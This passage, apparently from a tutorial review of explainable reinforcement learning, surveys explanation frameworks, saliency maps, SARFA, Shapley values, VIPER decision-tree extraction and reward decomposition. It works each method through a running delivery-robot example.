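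The framework is also partly a plan for agents that do not exist yet. Dazeley and colleagues point out that an agent without a model of its environment learns something closer to a habit than a goal. To make the goal node meaningful, they recommend agents that choose among several goals or weigh several objectives. In 2021 they knew of no work in reinforcement learning that explained events or expectations, and no system that covered the whole framework. The nearest attempts combined two or three nodes, as Madumal and colleagues did in their causal models of StarCraft II agents. A designer could easily write a sentence for every node without building the parts of the agent it describes, and the explanation would then be plausible but false.

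### How much to tell at once

A complete explanation can overload its recipient. Dazeley and colleagues cite a study by Anderson with 124 participants, in which people formed better mental models when they received explanations of both the agent's perception and its behaviour than when they received one or neither. But receiving both also imposed a disproportionately high mental load.

They solve this by spreading the explanation over a conversation. The system starts at the highest level, because those explanations are the most general, and moves down a level whenever the person wants more. Before answering, it checks the assumptions behind the question. Someone who asks "Why didn't you catch the ball?" assumes that the agent detected a ball. If it did not, the system skips the higher levels and explains what the agent perceived. The conversation ends when the person is satisfied, changes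 the subject or has heard every available explanation.

This procedure may start and stop in the wrong places. A visitor who is thinking of the short corridor probably wants to hear about the wet floor before the manager's rule. Satisfaction is also a weak reason to stop explaining, because a satisfied person may still misjudge the agent.

### Reasons, confidence and counterfactuals

The Reasons, Confidence and Counterfactuals (RCC) framework is a shorter checklist that leaves out most questions about the agent's intentions. It requires an explanation to give a reason for the output, indicate how confident the system is, and state what would have changed the result. The framework draws on the philosopher John Dorsch's theory of how AI can support human judgement without replacing it, which is described in *John Dorsch* (Peleška and Krutský, 2025). RCC was originally meant for supervised learning,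 in which a model learns from labelled examples. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) extended it to agents and applied it to literature from 2017 to 2025.

Two of the three parts are easy to supply for the delivery robot. The reason is that it falls on one attempt in ten in the short corridor, which costs more than the two steps it would save. The counterfactual follows from the Q-values. If p is the chance of a fall, then

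Q(short) = 10(1 − p) − 3 − 30p = 7 − 40p

which equals the long route's 5 when p is 0.05. The robot would therefore take the short corridor if it fell there less than once in twenty trips.

Confidence is harder to carry over from classifiers to agents. A classifier's confidence usually means the probability that its label is right. An agent's could mean the probability that a route succeeds, which is 90% for the short one, or how certain that 90% estimate is. Suppose the estimate comes from ten attempts with one fall. If the true fall rate were 4%, which would make the short route the better choice, ten attempts would still include at least one fall about a third of the time. If the estimate comes from 1,000 attempts with 100 falls, a true rate of 4% is practically impossible. The estimated Q-values are 3 and 5 in both cases, so a dispatcher who sees only those numbers cannot tell whether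 good evidence supports the detour.

Moll and Dorsch found two main strategies in the literature. Constructive methods generate an explicit explanation, such as "It took the long route because it often falls in the short corridor." Supportive methods provide visual or textual cues, such as a floor plan with the last step of the short corridor coloured red, and leave users to infer the reasoning.

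The user has to interpret the floor plan. Red could mean that the floor is slippery, that robots may not go there or that the sensors work badly there, so two people could understand the robot differently. The sentence removes that ambiguity, but it limits the user to information chosen in advance. A dispatcher who knows the building well might learn more from the plan, while a visitor might learn more from the sentence.

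Moll and Dorsch also report that studies rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. To measure this for the robot, a study could show dispatchers a series of mornings, some with a fall rate above 5% and some below, and count how often they correctly override the robot when they are given an explanation and when they are not.

### Explanations for each phase of an agent's life

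Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that people are involved in reinforcement learning from beginning to end, even when the finished agent works alone. They divide the work into four phases, adapted from models of software development, and set different requirements for explanations in each.

During development, reinforcement learning specialists define the problem, including the states, actions and reward function. They need explanations that let them compare versions of an agent, with quick ones for a first look and exhaustive ones for close inspection.

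In the learning phase, experts in the task guide the agent by rating its behaviour, recommending actions or demonstrating them. Explanations have to use terms these experts understand, and show both the current policy and the effect of their guidance. For example, a caretaker who has just told the robot to avoid wet floors should be able to see whether it now avoids all of them or only the one she pointed out. Explanations also have to arrive quickly enough to keep the interaction fluent, so Retzlaff and colleagues suggest measuring, in milliseconds, how long each one takes to produce.

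After evaluating an agent, people decide whether to deploy it, train it further or redefine the problem. They need a summary of what it has learned that still works for large models and allows comparison with an untrained model. They also need to test the agent's limits. For the building's safety officer, a useful summary would include the longest detour the robot will take to avoid the slippery floor.

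After deployment, end users need fast, clear and concise explanations that don't disrupt their work. Retzlaff and colleagues use the running example of a forestry robot that has to identify tree species, cross difficult ground and deal with bystanders. Bystanders may need only a light or a sound that signals where the robot is about to go.

The phases form a cycle, since the team can return to any earlier phase after finding a problem in evaluation. They also add timing to the division of audiences by role, because the same expert may need to see the effect of her advice in one phase and a summary of the whole policy in a later one. Gyevnar and Towers use a coarser split, between debugging an agent and working alongside it. The overview by Retzlaff and colleagues is less complete for deployment, where it lists only end users. It omits accident investigators and developers, although they expect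 developers to decide in that phase whether the agent should keep learning.

Retzlaff and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity in all four phases, and mental load from evaluation onwards. One of their proposed estimates of mental load is the size of an explanation, such as the number of features it mentions. Size is easy to count, but a short explanation can still be misleading.

### Behaviour as the thing to explain

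Sometimes people need an explanation of a habit that an agent shows over many trips. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes warehouse robots that drove towards each other at high speed and swerved at the last moment. Three robots collided and caused a large fire. An explanation of that collision might depend on details of that day, but the operators need to understand why the robots kept driving at each other.

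In their work on Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning (BXRL), Rachum and colleagues combined the categories of three surveys, including the one by Saulières, and counted papers by what their methods explain: 192 on policies, 105 on single actions, 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories (the course of one episode) and 3 on the agent's objective. They argue that none of these captures a behaviour. An action or a trajectory is too narrow, a policy includes everything else the agent does, and explanations of learning or objectives are not directed at the agent's actions. For example, a music recommender might play "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. The song is fine as a single recommendation, so explaining single actions would not reveal the problem.

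Their idea of behaviour comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being a smoker meant being likely to light a pipe in certain conditions. A behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and applies only in some situations. Rachum and colleagues formalise it as a behaviour measure:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers, so m assigns a number to every policy. A larger number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In the examples, m averages some feature of the policy's choices over a fixed set of situations. For tailgating, the situations are those with another vehicle close ahead, and the feature is the probability that the agent does not slow down.

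A measure of the delivery robot's caution could work in the same way. Suppose the robot can handle many floor plans, including four with the same slippery three-step corridor and long routes of 4, 5, 6 and 8 steps. Let m be the average probability, across these four plans, that the robot takes the long route. The long routes are worth 6, 5, 4 and 2, and the short one is worth 3, so the robot takes the long route on three of the four plans and m is 0.75. Lowering the penalty to 5 raises the short route's value to 5.5, so the robot takes the long route only on the first plan and m falls to 0.25. "Why is the robot so cautious?" can now be restated as "Why is m as high as 0.75?", and the comparison shows that the penalty is a large part of the answer.

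Contrastive questions take the same form. To ask why an agent prefers action a to action b in situation o, a researcher sets m(π) = π(a | o) − π(b | o), the difference between the probabilities of the two actions.

Because the set of situations is fixed, researchers can compute such a measure without running the agent. If the policy is a neural network, they can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the measure. Rachum and colleagues describe, but have not implemented, ways to adapt three existing methods to use these calculations. One would find the training experiences that strengthened a behaviour, another would divide responsibility for the behaviour among the agent's inputs, and the third would find the smallest change in the policy that would reduce the behaviour.

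Rachum and colleagues did define and track one measure, in a simulated highway where an agent gains reward for speed and loses it for crashing. They picked six situations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up had led to a crash two time steps later, and averaged the agent's probabilities of taking those actions. Early in training, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over 4 million time steps. It then began to speed up and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. As they acknowledge, the reward function is enough to explain this case. The case therefore shows that a behaviour can be measured, but not that the measure helps anyone understand it.

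Choosing which situations to measure is the hard part. A measure of overtaking based on changing lanes 20 metres behind another car would give a low score to an agent that changes lanes at 10 metres. An agent may also behave nonsensically in situations it never reaches, and including those situations would distort the measure. The definition allows any function from policies to numbers, even one that assigns 7 to every policy, so whoever writes the measure has to make sure it tracks a real behaviour.

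### The frameworks compared

Rachum and colleagues deliberately do not specify what form an explanation should take. BXRL therefore provides a precise way to state the question, while the other frameworks give more detail about what an answer should contain.

| Framework | Starting point | Unit explained | Audience | Tested with users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal XRL Framework (Dazeley and colleagues) | How people explain behaviour | A decision or outcome and the causes leading to it | Mainly people without technical training | No, though psychologists tested the everyday network behind it |
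| Reasons, Confidence and Counterfactuals (Moll and Dorsch) | What helps a person judge a system's output | Usually one decision | People who use the system's output to decide something | Not in the review, which applies it to published work |
| Four phases (Retzlaff and colleagues) | Stages of building and using an agent | Changes by phase, from a model version to a live action | Specialists, task experts, then end users | No |
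| BXRL (Rachum and colleagues) | A pattern that somebody has noticed | A behaviour, expressed as a number | Whoever defines the measure, most likely a developer | No; its proposers call for user studies |

Researchers could test whether a framework is useful by having some designers explain an agent with it and others explain the same agent without it, then comparing how well each group's explainees predict the agent or decide when to override it. Testing a single explanation would not settle the question, because a good designer might have written the same explanation without the framework.

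## Highlighting the inputs behind an action, and policies people can read

Two common ways to explain an agent's behaviour work directly with its policy. One marks the parts of the input that influenced an action, and the other makes the policy short enough to read.

### How a saliency map works

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input, coloured to show which parts affect its output most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, produced such maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. They blurred a small region of the image, fed the altered image to the agent's network and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this at points five pixels apart, or 256 points on an image of 80 by 80 pixels, and coloured the original image according to the size of the change at each point.

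The blurring step is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. A blur removes information, such as exactly where a ball is. Covering the region with a grey square would also add new edges, and the network might react to those.

The score for the region is

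S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions before converting the scores into probabilities, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences. A second map uses V, the network's estimate of the return from the current state, and scores each region as ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues show the action map in blue and the value map in red.

These maps can reveal faults that don't show in an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained agents to predict an expert agent's moves. For some agents, they added "hint" pixels encoding the expert's most likely move to the top of the screen. Control agents received random pixels there. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents depended on the hints.

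The maps also helped with debugging. They showed that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts that chase them. This prompted the researchers to check the reward function, and they found that being caught brought a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

### Keeping only the changes that concern the chosen action

A region can score highly without affecting the choice of action. Suppose a camera at the depot shows the delivery robot a wet patch in the short corridor and an open door that both routes pass through. If blurring the wet patch makes the short corridor look safe, the short route's Q-value rises from 3 to 7, while the long route's stays at 5. If blurring the door makes it look closed, both routes need two more steps. The short route's Q-value then falls to 1 and the long route's to 3, so the robot still chooses the long route.

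The robot's value estimate is the higher of the two Q-values. Removing the wet patch raises it from 5 to 7, and removing the door lowers it to 3. Both regions therefore score 2 on the value map, although only the wet patch matters to the choice of route. Another early method, by Rahul Iyer and colleagues, measures how far the Q-value of the chosen action drops. It scores the door 2 and the wet patch 0, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

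Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to solve this problem. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum covers all the actions. The method then measures how much this share falls when a region changes:

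Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The long route's share is 0.88. It falls to 0.12 without the wet patch, so Δp is 0.76. Without the door, the two Q-values still differ by 2, so the share stays at 0.88 and Δp is 0.

SARFA also checks whether the change mainly affects the other actions. It computes shares among those actions alone and measures how much they shift, using a standard distance between probability distributions called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. The final score combines both parts:

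K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. With only two routes, there is one other action, so D is 0 and K is 1. The wet patch scores 0.86 and the door scores 0.

Puri and colleagues illustrate SARFA with a chess position in which a bishop move traps two black pieces. Removing the white queen lowers the value of every move, so the earlier methods highlight it even though it plays no part in the trap. SARFA doesn't highlight the queen, and also gives a low score to a black pawn whose removal would only make a different bishop move more attractive.

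Ignoring that pawn makes sense if someone asks what makes the chosen move work, but less sense if they ask why the agent did not play the other move. The robot example has the same problem. Suppose there is a third, safe route of six steps, worth 4. The wet patch then scores 0.51, but would score 0.71 if K were fixed at 1. The wet patch is penalised because it affects the choice by making a rival route worse, even though it is the right answer to "Why not the short corridor?"

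To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than maps from the two earlier methods did. This shows that the maps look right to experts, but it doesn't test their fidelity to the chess program, which may choose the same move as an expert for different reasons.

### Testing what people conclude from the maps

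Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance where the hint pixels were. Someone who doesn't know what to look for has to guess what a coloured region means. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such guesses in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first examined 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

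Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring changes the pixels but not the game, and produces images the game could never generate. They instead used editable versions of two Atari games to change the game itself, then drew new maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. In Amidar, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. If an agent has learned a concept such as "a gap in the wall", the highlighting should follow the gap when the researchers move it.

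| Conclusion a viewer might draw | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at a gap in the bricks | They moved the bricks sideways, and in some tests the ball and paddle too | The colour on the gap was weaker after a move to the left and stronger after a move to the right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | They froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers | The agent earned less, by differing amounts, but the colour on the score hardly changed |
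| The Amidar agent identifies nearby enemies and so avoids them | They moved enemies closer and further away | The colour on an enemy had almost no relation to its distance |

The second result shows that a correct map can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The map correctly showed that the Amidar agent's output depended on the displayed score, since interfering with the score made the agent play worse. But the colour looked much the same whether the agent earned a little less or a lot less, so it didn't show how the agent used the score.

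Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by experiment. Their results show that a claim can seem obvious from a map and still fail a simple test. They examined only three claims, with agents trained by one algorithm, so they did not show that most of the 46 published claims are false.

The robot's map should be tested in the same way. If the end of the short corridor is red, the robot may recognise wet floors, or it may only have learned that this spot is bad. To find out which, an engineer could dry the corridor and wet the floor somewhere else. If the red stays where it was, the robot has learned the location and will probably walk into a puddle elsewhere.

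### Dividing the credit among several inputs

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose the short corridor is wet every morning, when a warning sign stands at the depot, and dry every afternoon, when the sign is gone. The robot takes the long route if it sees the sign or if its clock shows morning. Hiding only the sign or only the clock doesn't change the route, because the other input is enough. A method that removes one input at a time would therefore give both a score of zero.

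Shapley values solve this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a set F of n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C of inputs that leaves out i, |C| is the number of inputs in C, and v(C) is the result when only the inputs in C are known. This amounts to revealing the inputs one by one, crediting each with the change it causes, and averaging that credit over all possible orders.

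If half of the robot's trips are in the morning, someone who knows neither input would give the long route a probability of 0.5. On a morning trip, learning either the sign or the time raises this to 1, and then learning the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase, or 0.25.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total change, and an input that never makes a difference must get nothing. The proof guarantees a fair division of whatever v measures, but researchers still have to choose what v should measure, and those working on reinforcement learning have often been unclear about this.

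### Explaining an action, an outcome and a value estimate

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that Shapley values can miss the inputs behind an action when v is the agent's value estimate. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimated return is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The agent needs to see those two squares to avoid losing, but they don't help predict the result.

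Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore distinguish three things to explain. An explanation of behaviour divides the probability of an action among the inputs. An explanation of an outcome divides the return the agent actually earns, by working out how it would act and what it would earn if some inputs were hidden from it in the current state. An explanation of a prediction divides an estimate of the return, while the agent itself still sees every input.

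For the robot, the long route is worth 5 at any time of day. The short route is worth 3 on a wet morning and 7 on a dry afternoon. On a wet morning, the three explanations are:

| What is explained | Neither input known | Both inputs known | Credit to the sign and to the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of taking the long route | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 each |
| Outcome: return earned | 4 | 5 | +0.5 each |
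| Prediction: return expected by an observer | 6 | 5 | −0.5 each |

With neither input, the robot would choose each route half the time and earn 4 on average. With both the sign and the clock, it earns 5. An observer who doesn't know the time of day would predict 6, the average of 5 and 7, so learning that it is morning lowers the prediction. A dispatcher who saw only the −0.5 might think the sign harms the robot, when it only indicates a problem with the floor.

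An input can also affect behaviour but not the outcome. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that follows a road sign to the right at a junction where both routes are equally long, so the sign gets credit for the choice of direction but not for the return. Information can even worsen the outcome. In a simulated taxi task from their 2023 paper, knowing the passenger's destination before pick-up lowers the agent's return on average, because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting tends to drive to the destination with an empty taxi.

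### What happens when an input is missing

All of these calculations depend on what the agent would do without an input, and most policies don't specify this. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's choices over the states the agent visits that match the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but can credit an input the policy never uses.

Suppose the robot uses only the sign, not the clock. Since the sign is out every morning, an observer who knows the time can still tell what the robot will do, and this method gives the clock 0.25 as before. A manager might wrongly conclude that changing the clock would change the route.

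The main alternative fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones. It gives the sign 0.5 and the clock 0, which matches how this robot works. But it also requires running the policy on a sign out in the afternoon, which never happens in this building, and a neural network's response to a situation absent from its training may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method for this reason. The first method is better for learning what information an action reflects, but there is good reason to use the second to learn what the policy computes. Users need to know which method produced the numbers.

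### Making Shapley values affordable

The number of combinations doubles with each additional input. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 combinations, and 36 have almost 69 billion. For each combination, an exact calculation also has to average over the possible states.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network learns what the agent would do when some inputs are hidden, and another learns to output the Shapley values directly. In a small code-breaking game with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01.

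They then applied the method to a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Explaining the agent's behaviour took about 1.9 million training updates, hardly more than the 1.8 million needed for a version with 43 million states. Nobody can compute the exact values for games this large, so these results show that training converges, but not that the explanations are accurate. Errors in the first network also carry over to the second. On the small game, Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with single random samples, which removed this source of error and halved the training time.

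The method uses one neural network to explain another, so users have to trust an approximation that is itself hard to inspect. Beechey and Şimşek say that studies with users are still essential, partly to find out when the approximations become unreliable.

### Copying an agent into a decision tree

Saliency maps and Shapley values show which inputs matter in one state, but not the rule that connects them to an action. A decision tree shows that rule as a series of comparisons, each between an input and a cutoff.

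Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER, a widely used method for turning a trained agent into a tree. It repeats the following loop:

1. Run a policy and record the states it visits. The first round uses the trained agent, and each later round uses the latest tree.
2. Ask the trained agent what it would do in each recorded state, and label the state with that action.
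3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from the collection, in which states where a mistake could be costly appear more often.
5. Fit a decision tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Running the tree in step 1 matters because the tree's mistakes lead it to states that the trained agent would rarely visit, and it has to learn how to recover.

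The weight of a state in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the trained agent from that state, and min Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action there. At the depot, the robot's best route is worth 5 and its worst is worth 3, so the weight is 5 − 3 = 2. At a pillar that the robot can pass equally well on either side, the weight is 0, and the tree can ignore what the agent does there. Beside a staircase, where the right turn is worth 5 and a wrong one means an immediate fall (−1 − 30 = −31), the weight is 36. The staircase therefore counts 18 times as much as the depot. (Some methods for summarising an agent's behaviour use a similar gap to choose which moments to show.)

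The weights make the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that got a perfect score. DAGGER, an older method that uses the same kind of loop but not the Q-values, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, three nodes were enough. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to settings with several agents.

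### A copy can differ from the original

Bastani and colleagues also trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that controls a simulated running animal called half-cheetah. The tree earned a total reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189, and had 9,757 nodes.

Even a tree that earns the same reward as the original policy may describe its behaviour wrongly. For example, a tree that passes the pillar on the left can earn exactly as much as a robot that passes it on the right. The Pong tree also receives quantities such as the position and speed of the ball, while the original network receives screen images, so the tree cannot show which parts of the image the network uses.

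A simplified version of Pong shows how a copy can mislead. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in test games, but a mathematical check using software showed that it could still lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, though the researchers could not tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree by adding a question at the top, and proved that the new version never loses.

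If the team deploys the repaired tree, the proof and the explanation both apply to the policy in use. If they keep the network and use the tree only to explain it, the network may not share the tree's faults, and a proof about the tree guarantees nothing about the network.

A surrogate can match the original policy in every recorded state and still be wrong in others. For the robot that relies on either the sign or the clock, the tree "if the sign is out, take the long route; otherwise take the short one" is correct on every normal trip. But if the caretaker forgets the sign, the tree predicts the short route and the robot takes the long one. Anyone who reports a surrogate's fidelity should therefore say which states they tested it on.

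### When a tree is too large to read

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes policies that someone can trace in principle from those a person can work through unaided. Large VIPER trees are traceable only in principle, according to the paper, because a computer can always list the rules that led to an action but people cannot do the computation themselves.

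The limit also depends on whether the reader wants to understand a single decision (a local explanation) or the whole policy (a global one). Bastani and colleagues capped their Pong trees at a depth of 16 or less, so following one decision takes at most 16 comparisons, which is tedious but possible. The same tree can be far too large for a global explanation, because understanding the whole policy means keeping track of every endpoint. The Pong tree has 385 endpoints, and the half-cheetah tree has 4,879.

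Node counts are at best a rough guide to readability. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check, and they measured how long the checking took. They did not measure whether people understood the trees. A suitable test would give people trees of different sizes and record how accurately and quickly they predict the agent's next action. It should also include small trees with obscure inputs, since three questions about the robot's wheel torque may be harder to answer than ten about corridors and signs.

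### Shorter trees and programs

VIPER's trees are often larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that these trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. It optimises a tree directly instead of copying a network, so there is no network for the tree to misrepresent.

Trees can also be long because each question compares only one input with a cutoff. Suppose the robot works in many buildings, and p is the risk of a fall in the short corridor. With the usual rewards, its whole policy fits on one line:

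if extra steps < 40 × p, take the long route; otherwise take the short route

For detours of one to eight steps, an ordinary decision tree needs 15 questions to express the same policy, because it must approximate a sloping line with a staircase of cutoffs. The single line also shows the trade-off clearly, which would be hard to see in the 15 questions.

A policy written as a short program, like this one, is called a programmatic policy. Its drawback is that someone must supply suitable building blocks, such as "extra steps" and multiplication. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that some methods that learn such policies without copying a trained agent need carefully designed components, while others use large language models to try to explain what the agent has learned. For image inputs, many methods also need a neural network to identify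 the objects first. People can't read that network, and if it misclassifies a shadow as a puddle, even a clear program will send the robot the wrong way.

### Dividing the state space into simple regions

Recent work tries to add complexity only where a policy needs it. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) reviews several ways to make trees more compact. One is to use questions that combine several inputs, as the robot's one-line rule does. Trees built this way need fewer levels, but each question is harder to read.

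Their own method divides the possible states into regions and gives each region one linear formula, which multiplies every input by a number and adds the results to produce the action. Each region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, an arrangement called a Voronoi diagram.

The method starts with one region and fits its formula to recorded decisions of the trained agent. It then uses the agent's Q-values to rate the actions that the formula proposes in states far from the region's centre. The algorithm groups the states with the lowest ratings into clusters, places the centre of a new region in each cluster, fits new formulas and repeats. Deproost and colleagues report that the resulting policy preserves most of the original policy's quality.

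This procedure could waste regions because it ranks states by the Q-value of the proposed action, not by how much worse that action is than the agent's own choice. Suppose the robot's battery is nearly empty and every available action is worth about −20. Even if the formula copies the robot perfectly there, the state will still rank among the worst and may receive a new region it does not need. VIPER's weight avoids this by subtracting one value from another in the same state.

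The regions also become harder to use as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, such as the length of a detour and the risk of a fall, a person can draw the diagram and see which formula applies. A diagram with a dozen inputs can't be drawn this way, and finding the nearest centre means calculating the distance to each one. Each formula may be short, but a reader would need a computer to find out which one applies.

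## Explaining actions by the rewards an agent expects

The delivery robot's policy and its Q-values of 3 and 5 don't show why the long route is better, because training adds the expected rewards for each action into a single number. Several methods keep those rewards separate, so that people can compare what an agent expects from different actions.

### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

Many reward functions are sums to begin with. The one used to train agents for the game Dota 2 adds up more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth, but an agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent the separate items instead:

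R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q_c^π(s, a)

Both sums run over the reward types c. Each Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. The agent still maximises the total, so the split doesn't change which policy is best.

For the robot at the depot, the parts are:

| Reward type | Long route | Short route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
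| Delivery | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Steps | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Falls | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. The explanation answers the visitor's contrastive question by showing that the long route takes two extra steps but avoids falls and delivers slightly more often.

How the designer splits the reward into parts affects what people conclude. A fall brings a penalty and also prevents the delivery, so the slippery floor accounts for two of the bars, worth 4 together. With three extra steps, the robot would still take the long route, which would be worth 4 against 3, but someone who looked only at the bar for falls would think the extra steps cancel out the benefit of the detour.

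### The reasons that settle the choice

Ten reward types produce ten bars, which may be more than anyone wants to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the preference. Let Δ_c be the difference between the two actions for reward type c. The total disadvantage of the preferred action is

d = Σ |Δ_c|, summed over the types where Δ_c is negative

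The first part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than d. For the robot, d is 2 and avoided falls are worth 3, so MSX⁺ contains only avoided falls, not the extra deliveries.

The second part, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is necessary. If v is the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one, MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. Here v is 0 because MSX⁺ has only one member, and the extra steps are enough to exceed it. The full explanation is that the falls avoided on the long route outweigh its extra steps.

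If the penalty for a fall were 15, avoided falls would be worth only 1.5, and MSX⁺ would also have to include the extra deliveries (1.5 + 1 = 2.5). Without the deliveries, v would be 1.5, and the two extra steps would outweigh it. When one action is better in every respect, both sets are empty.

A minimal sufficient explanation can leave out serious disadvantages. When a single advantage outweighs all the disadvantages combined, MSX⁻ lists only one disadvantage, even if the action has five. A safety officer who wants to know every disadvantage of a route needs the full chart.

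### Making the parts match the policy

The parts are only useful if they describe what the agent will actually do. Q-learning updates each value using the best action in the next state, but the best action for deliveries may not be the best one for avoiding falls. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a version called decomposed reward Q-learning, which first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total and then moves every part towards

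r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

They proved that if a table holds the values and training meets the usual conditions for Q-learning, every part converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in a grid small enough to calculate the exact values, the parts a network learned came very close to them.

An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates each part's values as if the agent will next take the best action for that part, so the values can depend on futures that the agent cannot combine. In the same grid, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to the chest. Its values showed that taking the treasure ended the episode, while any other move seemed to leave time to collect some gold as well as the treasure. HRA had calculated the value for gold as if the agent would go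 for the gold next, and the value for treasure as if it would go for the treasure.

Another alternative, based on an algorithm called SARSA, learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. If the robot sometimes fell down a staircase while exploring, its value for falls would remain negative there even if the trained robot always passed the stairs safely.

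Decomposition can also expose problems in agents that seem to work. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. An agent trained with decomposed reward Q-learning landed safely, but its decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add for progress, such as getting closer to the pad, to speed up learning. The penalty for crashing hardly affected its decisions, even close to the ground. The HRA agent crashed, and its chart showed that it preferred not to fire the engine because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting.

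The HRA agent also had large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to the training software, which produced small positive errors early on and then amplified them. Such an error would be hard to notice in a single total, since the total can be positive.

These case studies show what experts can find with the charts, while Anderson's 124-person study tested reward bars on non-experts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. It uses the separate value estimates for each part of the reward to find out why training has failed.

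### Splitting the same value by time

Named parts don't show when rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each Q-value with a list of the rewards expected at each step:

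up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

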